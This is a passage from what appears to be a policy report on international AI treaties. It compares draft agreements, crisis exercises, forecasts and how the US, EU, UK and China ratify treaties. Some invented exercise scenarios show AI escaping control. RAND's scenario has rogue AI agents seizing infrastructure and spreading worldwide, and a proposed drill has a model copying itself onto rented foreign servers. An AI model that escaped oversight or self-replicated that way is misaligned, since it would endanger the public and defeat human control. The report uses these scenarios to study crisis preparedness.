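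To avoid this, Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid. The convention itself would set detailed duties where states already agree, and an institution would check compliance from the start. On other issues, the convention would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Countries that complied could get access to each other's markets or to some of the benefits of AI.

States may not yet agree on much. The evidence offered for agreement is mainly UN resolutions that call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and a government can vote for those words without accepting any particular ban. One suggested red line would cover highly advanced systems that can plan over longer periods. Companies now sell models that work on a task for hours, so this line could outlaw products already in daily use. Deadlines for protocols may also achieve little, since states can fulfill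 a duty to negotiate without reaching agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its parties since 1970 to pursue nuclear disarmament talks in good faith, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

Villalobos and Maas describe the design without drafting the articles. They also concede that, with AI, there may not be enough time to start with vague commitments.

### When the limits would end

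A government asked to stop its companies from training larger models will want to know for how long. Article XV of MIRI's draft agreement sets an unlimited duration, and the agreement includes no conditions for lifting the restrictions. In the paper's explanation of the agreement, MIRI suggests lifting them once there is a field of safety research with years of successes, a consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

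Finke tries to fill this gap in a paper for a July 2026 workshop. None of the past agreements the paper surveys, from START to the Paris Agreement, specifies an achievement that would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave. Finke therefore separates the conditions for relaxing a cap, which would then rise in steps, from the conditions for ending the agreement.

The paper rates several kinds of condition for lifting the limits. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection to the danger. A period without AI accidents is also easy to check, but it would not show that larger models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but it has little precedent, and experts do not agree on how to measure it.

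Finke proposes postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties had not accepted any conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government could therefore end the cap by refusing an extension, whereas under MIRI's draft it could keep the cap by refusing a change. Companies could spend the fifth year buying chips to use once the cap expired, a danger that Finke recognises in any fixed term.

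The notice periods differ for a similar reason. Finke allows a state to withdraw after four months so that members can respond before a country outside the agreement finishes building a large data centre. The fastest one so far took about four months. MIRI's 12-month notice is meant to give everyone else time to remove the leaver's chips. If the chips weren't removed, a state with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations about a month after Finke's notice period ended.

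Past withdrawals give some reason for caution. The United States used an "extraordinary events" clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many states still do not recognise its withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty, which MIRI uses as a precedent for a low ceiling, ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice.

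### How the four compare

| | MIRI agreement | Conditional treaty | Hybrid framework | Finke's exit rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training, chips, chip factories and research | Models above a compute threshold | Most AI issues, including benefit-sharing | Added to an existing compute cap |
| Trigger | 10²² operations for approval, 10²⁴ for the ban | Threshold for audits, unacceptable risk for a pause | Entry into force for agreed duties, protocols for the rest | Accepted conditions for relaxing the cap, or five years |
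| Verification | Inspectors, chip registers, national intelligence | Audits, chip tracking, reports from cloud companies | An institution at work from the start, methods open | Left to the agreement that sets the cap |
| Amendment | Consensus of the United States and China | Institutes revise the threshold | New protocols | The cap rises in steps |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, after giving up large clusters | Not covered | Not covered | Ends after five years unless extended; four months' notice |

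MIRI's draft has the clearest core, but it comes close to failing on modularity because its parts depend on one another. The training ban needs the chip register, and the register becomes less useful each year unless the research limits hold. Scher and colleagues expect governments would in practice spread the contents over several agreements, and the chip register and the advance notice of training runs could stand alone. The draft's enforcement measures are strong against small states but weak against the two states that matter most.

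The conditional treaty is more modular, since a government could adopt the security audits or the reporting by cloud companies separately. Its core is unfinished until someone defines an unacceptable risk. Its enforcement is at least usable, because each government would only have to stop its own companies, but other states could do little if one refused. The framework convention is built from modules and has almost no fixed core yet. Restricting access to markets is probably the most realistic penalty in any of the four designs, because governments already do it. Finke's rules are themselves a module. They rely mainly on the threat of damage to a state's reputation to secure compliance, which may not be enough if a government thinks it is about to lose a race.

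A diplomat could borrow several of MIRI's clauses today with light editing:

- the formula that converts different chips into H100 equivalents;
- the contents of the chip register and its 90-day updates;
- the promise not to interfere with other parties' satellites and sensors, which comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty;
- the protections for whistleblowers, which cancel any confidentiality agreement that would silence them;
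- the timetable for answering complaints.

The definition of a training run is nearly ready. It covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it seems to leave out the computing used to generate training data. It also doesn't add up smaller runs on the same model, so a developer could ask for ten runs that are each just under the ceiling for further training. Inspectors could refuse the later runs, but the text does not require them to.

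Other clauses are placeholders. The draft leaves the definitions of an AI chip and a chip factory, and how inspectors would monitor either, to later annexes, noted in square brackets. The list of approved training techniques has not been written. Research is restricted if it would "materially advance toward ASI", a test that would need pages of examples before a scientist could follow it. Scher and colleagues stress that the thresholds are guesses, included to make the text feel concrete.

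### Does it help to draft in advance?

MIRI argues that leaders who suddenly want an agreement will need something they can adopt quickly. A full text also shows that the idea can be turned into duties and procedures, and the precedents show that governments have accepted similar ones before. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent suggests states could carry out a measure, but not that it would work for AI.

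The opposing argument is that treaties rarely start this way. Governments first agree on a general aim and then bargain over the details, which depend on what each government needs from the others. An outsider cannot know that beforehand. Two of MIRI's own examples support this view. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to later agreements between each country and the IAEA, and START I took nine years of intermittent talks. The framework convention is designed to follow the same sequence. Villalobos and Maas add that a detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in bad rules for decades, because treaties are so hard to amend. Some scholars whom Scholefield and colleagues review doubt that any treaty is feasible soon and would work on non-binding declarations instead.

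Government experts wrote the earlier drafts that shaped the Chernobyl conventions, and governments wrote those that shaped the Kigali Amendment. Drafts by outsiders have a more mixed record. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and campaigners published a model treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, with detailed stages and inspections, and Costa Rica had the United Nations circulate it. When governments negotiated a ban 20 years later, they chose a much shorter text and left most of the verification for later. Costa Rica had more success with a plan by Swiss campaigners for independent visits to prisons, which it submitted to the United Nations in 1980. In 2002 states adopted a protocol that built on this idea and added national inspectors as a second system.

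Drafting an agreement is useful even if no government adopts the text, because it forces choices that a statement of aims can avoid. Article X of MIRI's draft, for example, might let the United States and China each veto an inspection of themselves. Readers wouldn't notice this problem in a call for "robust verification", but they can see it in the draft, and someone can fix it before a negotiation depends on the text.

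Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist and that governments should write the real one. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies version adds that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. They would need a government willing to sponsor the text, as Costa Rica did for the Swiss campaigners. That government would probably start with the chip register and leave out the air strikes.

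## Crises as openings for agreement, and exercises that rehearse them

A sponsor can propose a text, but other governments still have to want it. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House think governments may want an AI agreement only after a crisis. They do not wish for one, and they call preparing for it a second-best plan, but they expect whatever governments have prepared beforehand to shape the rules that follow.

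### How a shock could break the deadlock

A binding agreement faces obstacles beyond the American and Chinese objections. International organisations cannot enforce rules on powerful states, and talks that need everyone's consent tend to settle on the weakest wording. Companies know far more about their systems than governments do. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues reckon is less than the big laboratories spend in a week. Governments also disagree about basic facts, so they would struggle to agree on whether someone had broken a rule.

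A disaster puts pressure on governments to act. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a rare, highly visible shock that concentrates harm and attention. After such a shock, leaders take over decisions from their ministries and make them faster, and companies or officials who would normally block a measure find it harder to do so. This opportunity is temporary, because attention shifts and the usual opponents regroup.

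Leaders rarely have time to found a new organisation during that opening, so they give more power to one that already has staff and a mandate, and they use whatever drafts exist. The Chernobyl conventions followed this pattern, and the three cases that Wilkinson and colleagues examine followed it in part.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 began in the American mortgage market. It wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets, and banks failed in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries used the emergency powers they already had. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, the weak Financial Stability Forum became the stronger Financial Stability Board, and the Basel III rules made banks hold more capital. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis too, but they had little say in the new rules.

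WannaCry was a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded payment in bitcoin. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A security researcher halted the spread on the first evening by registering a web address. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no institution had authority over the problem.

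COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count, and estimates of the true toll run from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make governments follow its advice. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. The organisation's members took until May 2025 to adopt a Pandemic Agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that much of what it should contain is missing or non-binding.

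From these cases they conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if:

- nobody can deny what the problem is;
- it hurts all the major powers about equally;
- it falls in a field where people already trust technical experts;
- that field already has bodies or procedures for coordination.

The list is sensible, but three cases chosen for their variety cannot show which condition matters most. The financial crisis is the only case that met all four conditions, and it did not lead to a treaty. Basel III and the Financial Stability Board's standards are not legally binding, and each country writes them into its own law. In 2008, many foreign leaders blamed the United States but still cooperated with it because their own banks were failing, which suggests that shared harm may matter more than who is to blame.

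### A crisis with no agreed cause

An AI disaster might easily fail the first condition. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has written a scenario of this kind and put it to officials. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a huge cyberattack takes over driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking control of factories.

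The table applies the four conditions to each week.

| Condition | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Undeniable problem | The deaths are clear, but the culprit isn't | The culprit is clear, but its aims and its maker may not be |
| Equal harm | Attacks reported worldwide, extent unknown | Every major power is at risk |
| Trusted experts | Cybersecurity agencies | Mostly AI company staff, whose employer may be at fault |
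| Existing coordination | A US–China incident channel without published procedures | The same |

The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and collaborate closely with it at the same time. Fear of a second attack also pushed players towards more aggressive choices.

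By the Chatham House conditions, the first week of RAND's scenario is a bad time to seek an agreement and the second is much better. But in the second week, RAND's briefers told the players that no government was behind the attack. In a real crisis, China or the United States would have to believe the other's finding that this was so. That could take months, and one of them might retaliate before then.

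Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that countries prepare to investigate together and name a cause jointly. Their example is Britain and its partners blaming Russia for cyberattacks, but partners can agree on a cause much more easily than rivals can. The players took a more modest approach and looked for steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A crisis text could do the same, with A and B promising to preserve their records, isolate affected machines and exchange samples of the code, and leaving the question of blame for later.

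### Why the main powers may not want one

In 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht reached a similar conclusion about crises through more pessimistic reasoning. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that many proposals treat the problem as one of coordination and assume that a clever enough design would satisfy everyone. Leicht thinks no such design exists, because the main powers have little to gain.

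The United States can regulate its own companies, so it needs nothing from other countries on AI. It may want trade concessions or military bases, but not more AI regulation. Any country that supported a Chinese proposal would come under American suspicion and might lose access to American chips. Smaller powers have little to offer, and Washington or Beijing could see their proposals as attempts to catch up.

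Leicht also doubts that a bargain would survive the time needed to negotiate it. Governments keep realizing how important AI is, and each time they reconsider what they want. The European Union's AI Act began as technical consumer legislation. When AI became a political subject, more senior people took over and reopened compromises they had not made, and the act nearly failed. A treaty that started with deepfakes and ended with weapons would face the same problem.

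So Leicht expects agreements to come late and to cover narrow problems, and points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval race after the First World War stopped when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little use for more ships, not through reasoned argument. The cost of the race created that opening without any disaster, and rising spending on AI could conceivably create another.

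Events since then have partly contradicted this argument. The United States and China reopened talks on AI in 2026 without a catastrophe to prompt them. But they have not agreed to any limits on what either may build, so the central claim about incentives has held up.

Counting on a single great shock to prompt agreement is also risky. RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. If they do, governments and voters could get used to them, as they largely have to data breaches. Leicht thinks a "wake-up call" is already becoming less likely, because policymakers are growing used to AI progress itself.

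### Hasty and unfair rules

Even if a crisis brings leaders together, they may write bad rules. Leicht compares such talks to the 1919 negotiation of the Treaty of Versailles, when politicians who wanted to punish Germany ignored expert advice. Historians still argue about how much of what followed was the treaty's fault, but leaders negotiating after an AI crisis could ignore expert advice too.

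Suppose an AI model from country B causes a blackout in country A. At a summit ten days later, A's leader demands inspectors in B's data centres and refuses any in A's. B gives in because A threatens to cut off its supply of chips. The inspections would cover only half of the relevant computing power, and B's next government would have good reason to end them.

A text drafted before the blackout would probably be fairer, because neither side could know which would be to blame. This seems a better reason to draft early than speed. But early drafting protects only the governments that take part. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries left out of AI talks could have rules imposed on them, as poorer countries did after 2008, and they want crisis planning to include help for those countries.

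Leicht wants experts to keep narrow proposals "in the drawer". These should be written in the vocabulary of the ministries that would use them and be easy to split up, so that leaders at a late-night meeting could adopt one part without accepting the rest. Some people will object, often correctly, that such a proposal ignores the danger they fear most.

### Four years, and perhaps one

If a shock made both Washington and Beijing want limits on training, they would take about four years to sign an agreement, according to one researcher's 2023 estimate, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years. The estimate counts from the point when fear of extreme AI risks among policymakers and the public is strong enough to make drastic measures possible.

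The estimate begins with five groups of past agreements.

| Group | Weight | Average time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements between the IAEA and richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

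The weighted average is:

(0.1 × 3.4) + (0.2 × 3.9) + (0.2 × 9.4) + (0.2 × 2.9) + (0.3 × 3.2) ≈ 4.5 years

The researcher then shortened this to four, mainly because frightened leaders should move faster.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the IAEA group measures something different, the time from a country's joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty until its inspection agreement took effect. Without that group, the average falls to 3.3 years. It could be too low because all five groups include only agreements that governments finished, which leaves out failed talks such as those on the biological weapons protocol. The estimate also applies only if the two governments negotiate seriously. The researcher put the chance of that at about 40 per cent, even after a shock in both countries and with campaigners pushing hard.

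By contrast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems and lose its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. The forecast, from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

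If the shock came today, in early December 2026, the comparison would look like this.

| Date of the superhuman AI researcher | Months from now | Shortfall if talks take 2 years | Shortfall if talks take 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027, the group's main model fitted to recent evidence | 2 | 22 months | 46 months |
| End of 2027 | 13 | 11 months | 35 months |
| Mid-2028, the slowest of its simpler methods | 18 | 6 months | 30 months |
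| End of 2028, its most bullish member's even-odds date in August | 25 | None | 23 months |

For an agreement to be signed by the end of 2027, preparation would therefore have to shorten the four years by nearly three. A later shock would leave even less time.

These dates deserve some scepticism. They moved by a year or more in three months, chiefly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The group had previously overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. An agreement signed six months after the milestone could still be worth having, though there would be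 more to control by then.

Preparation could probably save much of the time spent on drafting and definitions, and some of the time spent on verification, though only for the simpler methods. A text meant for 2027 could include chip registers and site visits, but not secure monitors on chips, which Scher and Thiergart expected to take at least two years. Preparation would save the least time on bargaining over who gives up what, which is often the slowest part. The 1986 conventions were quick partly because they required very little of their parties.

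Governments could also postpone the deadline. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. If A and B each paused their largest training runs for six months, their negotiators would gain about as much time as a finished draft might save. But A and B would have to trust each other during those months without the verification they were still negotiating.

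### How an exercise works

People who may have to handle such a crisis can practise in scenario exercises, where they take on roles and respond to an invented event as it unfolds. A tabletop exercise is one they carry out through discussion, without moving real forces or equipment.

The organisers first assign roles. In RAND's exercises, 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players then receive information, usually less than they would like. RAND gives them intelligence reports and a briefing from an expert, whom they can question. Next they make their moves, which in RAND's exercises means agreeing on what to recommend to the president.

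A referee may then use fixed rules, dice or personal judgement to decide what those moves achieve, which is called adjudication. RAND mostly avoids adjudication by writing both halves of the story in advance, so nothing the players choose in the first week can prevent the events of the second. This makes the sessions easy to compare, but players never see their own plan go wrong. In a final debrief, they discuss what they would have done differently and what they wish had existed beforehand. The session takes two hours and requires no preparation, which makes it easier for busy officials to take part.

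### What the exercises have found

*Intelligence Rising* is one of the oldest of these games. Its designers started it in 2018 as a loose scenario exercise and gave it firmer rules the following year. Teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically more powerful AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) drew on the first 30 games and recommended the method for finding critical decision points and gaps in research. The three lead facilitators later reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, while an independent party questioned them. They found that races between the teams were destabilising, that cybersecurity mattered more than many players expected, and that unexpected crises could change a game's direction. Teams often reached international agreements but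 then had trouble maintaining them.

RAND has run far more sessions. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in the programme's first year, or about 13 people per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds and lists international partners among the players.

Four of these runs used the robot scenario and were held over two months from the spring of 2025. In all four, players wanted to shut down vulnerable machines selectively but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most exposed or how to reach the companies that ran them. They also wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up ahead of time so that officials on both sides would already know the subject. The two governments agreed on an incident channel about a year and a half later, though there is no evidence that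 the exercises influenced the agreement.

According to Smith and colleagues' list of participants, the mix of players varied widely between sessions. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in the last session, while the third session had one official and 11 analysts. Players in every session wanted a back channel, so the wish does not depend on one kind of player. But all of them were playing Americans, and nobody played China.

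RAND has used the same format for other crises, including the one in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports requests for better biological surveillance, early warning, and monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. All three would be useful to an inspectorate, although the exercise was about American preparedness.

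The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*. In its exercises, one player often plays the AI systems. A profile of the group, *AI Futures Project*, mentions participants from universities, technology and public policy. The group's best-known result is the *AI 2027* scenario, but readers cannot easily tell which events in it came from players and which from the writers.

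In the spring of 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios now.

### What an exercise can and cannot tell a negotiator

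Exercises are good at exposing gaps. They can reveal that three people each believe another agency is responsible for a decision, that nobody has a telephone number they would need, or that two lawyers read the same word differently. These problems are real even though the scenario is invented, and one clear instance is enough to show them, so it hardly matters that there are few players.

These exercises are poor at predicting whether states will agree. A player who accepts a cap on training doesn't lose a company, an election or a military advantage. The people who volunteer also tend to be interested in AI risk already, and scenario writers push them in a certain direction, often on purpose. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control, and by the second week their scenario left players with few alternatives to working with China. All four groups favoured cooperation, but this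 is therefore weak evidence about what a real president would do. The agreements in *Intelligence Rising* have the same weakness. Their tendency to collapse is still worth a negotiator's attention, because players had less reason to cheat than governments do.

Exercises can also reveal problems that then go unfixed. In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. It revealed confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of money and equipment. Most of those problems remained when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

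### An exercise for a notification clause

A and B could use an exercise to test one sentence of a draft agreement: "Each party shall promptly notify the other of any serious incident involving an AI system in its jurisdiction." Each side would have four players in its own room. A's players would be a company's head of security, a government duty officer, a ministry lawyer and a minister. B's would be a hospital's head of security, a duty officer, an intelligence analyst and a minister. Three referees would hold a sealed account of what really happened.

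Each half hour of play would stand for six hours.

| Time | What A's room learns | What B's room learns |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The company, but not the government, finds that a model under test has copied itself to rented servers | Nothing |
| 6 hours | Some of the servers are in B, and the company wants to be sure before telling anyone | A hospital reports strange traffic from A |
| 12 hours | One copy is still running | The analyst suspects A's armed forces |
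| 18 hours | A journalist calls | The same journalist calls |

The players could send a message at any time. The referees would answer questions only if the person asking had the legal power to get the answer, and they would let B's players decide whether to retaliate. The referees would also record how long the first alert took, who approved it, whether the hospital could tell from it what to disconnect, and what B's minister believed before and after reading it.

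Half the groups would use the original sentence. The others would use a stricter one, requiring an alert within six hours of anyone in the company or government learning that an AI system had entered a computer in the other country without permission. In a few sessions, the sealed account would reveal that A's intelligence service had sent the model deliberately. Those sessions would test whether a government could use the clause as cover for an attack. Chinese and American participants should sometimes swap the countries they play, and should work from both language versions of the text.

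Eight sessions with one version of the clause would be enough to find most serious faults. If a fault trips up one group in four, the chance that all eight miss it is:

0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10

The sessions would provide much less evidence about reliability. Even if all eight groups sent a good alert in time, the clause could still fail in nearly a third of cases (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). A and B should use the results to identify what needs fixing.

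In the debrief, the participants in each room would read what those in the other had known at each stage, and then everyone would mark up the sentence. They would probably argue about the meaning of "serious" and about whether "promptly" runs from the company's discovery or the government's. They might also find a problem that redrafting could not fix, such as the duty officer having nothing to send because the company refuses to hand over its records and A's lawyer cannot name a law that requires it to.

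## Legal authority at home to negotiate and carry out an agreement

Before it can keep an agreement on AI, a government needs the legal power to bind the state towards other states and the legal power to make companies and its own agencies do what it has promised. A better-worded treaty will not help if, for example, no law makes a company hand over its records.

State A could easily have the authority to negotiate an agreement without the authority to carry it out. Its president might ratify a cap on training runs, a company might start a run above the cap, and A's officials might find that no law lets them stop it. A would still be in breach towards State B, because Article 27 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) bars a state from using its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States signed but never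 ratified it, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law.

### Who can commit a state

Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the US–China dialogue on AI, would each normally need a document called "full powers" to sign a treaty, because neither is a head of state, head of government or foreign minister. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host country without this document, but normally needs it to sign. If an official signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

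Skipping a legally required step at home is a much weaker excuse for not following a treaty. Suppose state A's president ratified the cap without a vote that A's constitution requires. A could escape the treaty only if the violation was obvious to other states and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

A country that signs a treaty has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. In 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations in a short letter that the United States would not join the treaty creating the International Criminal Court, which Bill Clinton had signed 16 months earlier. A new president could do the same with an AI treaty that a predecessor had signed but the country had not yet joined.

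Provisional application commits a state more firmly. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and applied it provisionally for the month before it took effect, so inspectors could start work on 1 October. Russia applied an energy treaty provisionally from 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under the treaty to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. A and B could provisionally apply a notification clause, but provisionally applying a cap would put both governments at risk of an immediate breach if their laws did not yet cover training runs.

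### The American routes

American officials need written authorisation from the secretary of state, or an officer the secretary has chosen, before they hold even exploratory discussions about a treaty or other significant agreement. The Department of State's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its staff manual, calls this the Circular 175 procedure. The office that wants to negotiate writes a memorandum and clears it with the department's lawyers, its congressional staff and other interested agencies. It attaches a legal analysis and any draft text. The office must make a separate request for permission to sign.

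A language officer must also certify that both versions of a bilingual text have the same meaning before anyone signs it. The officer might reasonably refuse if one version said "super intelligence" and the other used the Chinese term for artificial intelligence. The Treasury under Bessent could not avoid the State Department by making an agreement in its own name, because a federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw forbids any agency from concluding an agreement without consulting the secretary of state.

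The department's lawyers then recommend a route, based partly on whether the agreement involves risks for the whole nation, whether Congress would have to pass further laws, and how long the agreement would last. For a cap on training, all three factors would favour involving Congress.

A treaty under the US Constitution needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty seven weeks after it was signed in 1963, but it has never voted on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it received in 1994.

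Congress can instead approve an agreement by statute, with a majority in each house. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), lawmakers can give permission before the negotiations, approve the result afterwards, or require both. In 1972 Congress took about four months to approve an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. For agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, it has given permission in advance, and most take effect unless Congress votes against them during a waiting period. A statute is practical for AI because the same act can approve the agreement and impose duties on companies. However, opponents in the Senate can usually delay a bill until 60 senators vote to end debate, and many senators would resent losing their say over a major arms agreement.

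The president can make some agreements alone, as Richard Nixon did in 1971 when the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents. The incident channel for AI could have the same legal basis. A training cap probably could not, at least if it covered military models, because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act forbids the government to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or a statute. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a president cannot turn an international obligation into domestic law without Congress. A president could therefore promise to alert China within six hours of an incident, but that promise alone would not require a company to report the incident in time.

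A political commitment is the quickest kind of agreement to make and the easiest to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this form, and Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. But the government must now report important non-binding instruments to Congress, as well as binding agreements, under a rule that the Department of State (2023) issued to carry out a new law.

### Brussels, London and Beijing

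Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out how the EU makes international agreements. The European Commission recommends talks, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, authorises them, names the negotiator and can attach instructions. The Council later decides whether to sign the agreement and whether to apply it provisionally. For an agreement on commercial AI, the Council would also need the European Parliament's consent, because the two make law together in that field. National security is the responsibility of the member states, so each would need to join separately if a cap covered military models. That can be slow. Some member states had still not ratified a 2016 trade agreement with Canada eight years later.

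The British government can negotiate and sign a treaty without asking Parliament. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, it must normally lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can block ratification by voting against it repeatedly, but has never done so. A treaty does not change British law by itself, so ministers would need an act of Parliament before they could make companies obey a cap.

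China's 1990 law on treaty procedure requires ministries to get approval from the State Council, the country's cabinet, before negotiating in the name of the state. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must approve political treaties and any treaty that differs from existing Chinese law, while the State Council can approve many less important treaties. The Standing Committee meets about every two months and rarely resists the Communist Party's leaders, so approval can be quick if those leaders want it. They can also delay it indefinitely, as they have with the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty.

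| Route | Who must approve | Possible use for AI | Time taken in one past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | A cap that includes military models | 4 years 3 months from signature (chemical weapons) |
| US statute | Both houses and the president | The same, with duties on companies in one act | 4 months from signature (missiles, 1972) |
| US president alone | The president | An incident channel | In force on signature (nuclear accidents, 1971) |
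| US political commitment | The president | A joint declaration | Immediate (nuclear launch decisions, 2024) |
| European Union | The Council, usually with Parliament's consent | A cap on commercial models | 21 months from authorisation to signature (Council of Europe AI convention) |
| United Kingdom | The government, unless the Commons objects | A cap, once an act binds companies | At least 21 sitting days from laying the text |
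| China | The Standing Committee or the State Council | A cap, or a narrower agreement between ministries | Almost 4 years from signature (chemical weapons) |

### Seven years to inspect an American chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a government negotiates a treaty before it has the legal authority to carry it out. The United States signed in January 1993, and President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate that November. After the Republicans won control of the Senate in 1994, Jesse Helms, a determined opponent of the treaty, became chairman of the committee that handles treaties. Supporters secured a vote for September 1996 but called it off when they realised they would lose.

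The administration then spent months bargaining with Helms and the majority leader, Trent Lott. On 24 April 1997, five days before the convention entered into force, the Senate consented by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions. One condition required officials to get a warrant if an owner refused to admit inspectors, and for a challenge inspection it had to be a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Another barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad.

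The United States was now a party, but the government could not yet make companies declare their chemicals. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, agencies issued the detailed rules at the end of 1999, and international inspectors visited their first American chemical company in May 2000. Inspectors had been visiting companies in other countries for most of the previous three years.

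That first visit took place seven years and four months after signature. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about 3,000-fold in the same time.

The 1998 law also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. Critics pointed out that any other country could copy the clause. Congress also wrote the convention's broad definition of a chemical weapon into criminal law, and federal prosecutors used it against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on surfaces to hurt her husband's lover. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014. A definition that works well between governments can be too broad for a criminal court, and a loosely worded ban on dangerous AI could have the same problem.

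### The test ban vote of 1999

Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. Helms refused to hold hearings on it until the Senate had dealt with two other matters he wanted to defeat. In the summer of 1999 the Democrats campaigned publicly for a vote. Lott, who had been counting votes against the treaty, suddenly offered to hold one within about two weeks, and the Democrats accepted.

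Opponents had set the treaty's supporters up to lose. In a few days of Senate hearings, the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories gave cautious answers about whether they could keep old warheads reliable without testing. Newspapers reported that the CIA could not be sure of detecting very small Russian tests. Clinton and 62 senators, who signed a letter, asked for the vote to be delayed, but a few Republicans refused to allow it. On 13 October the treaty received 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 it would have needed if every senator had voted for or against.

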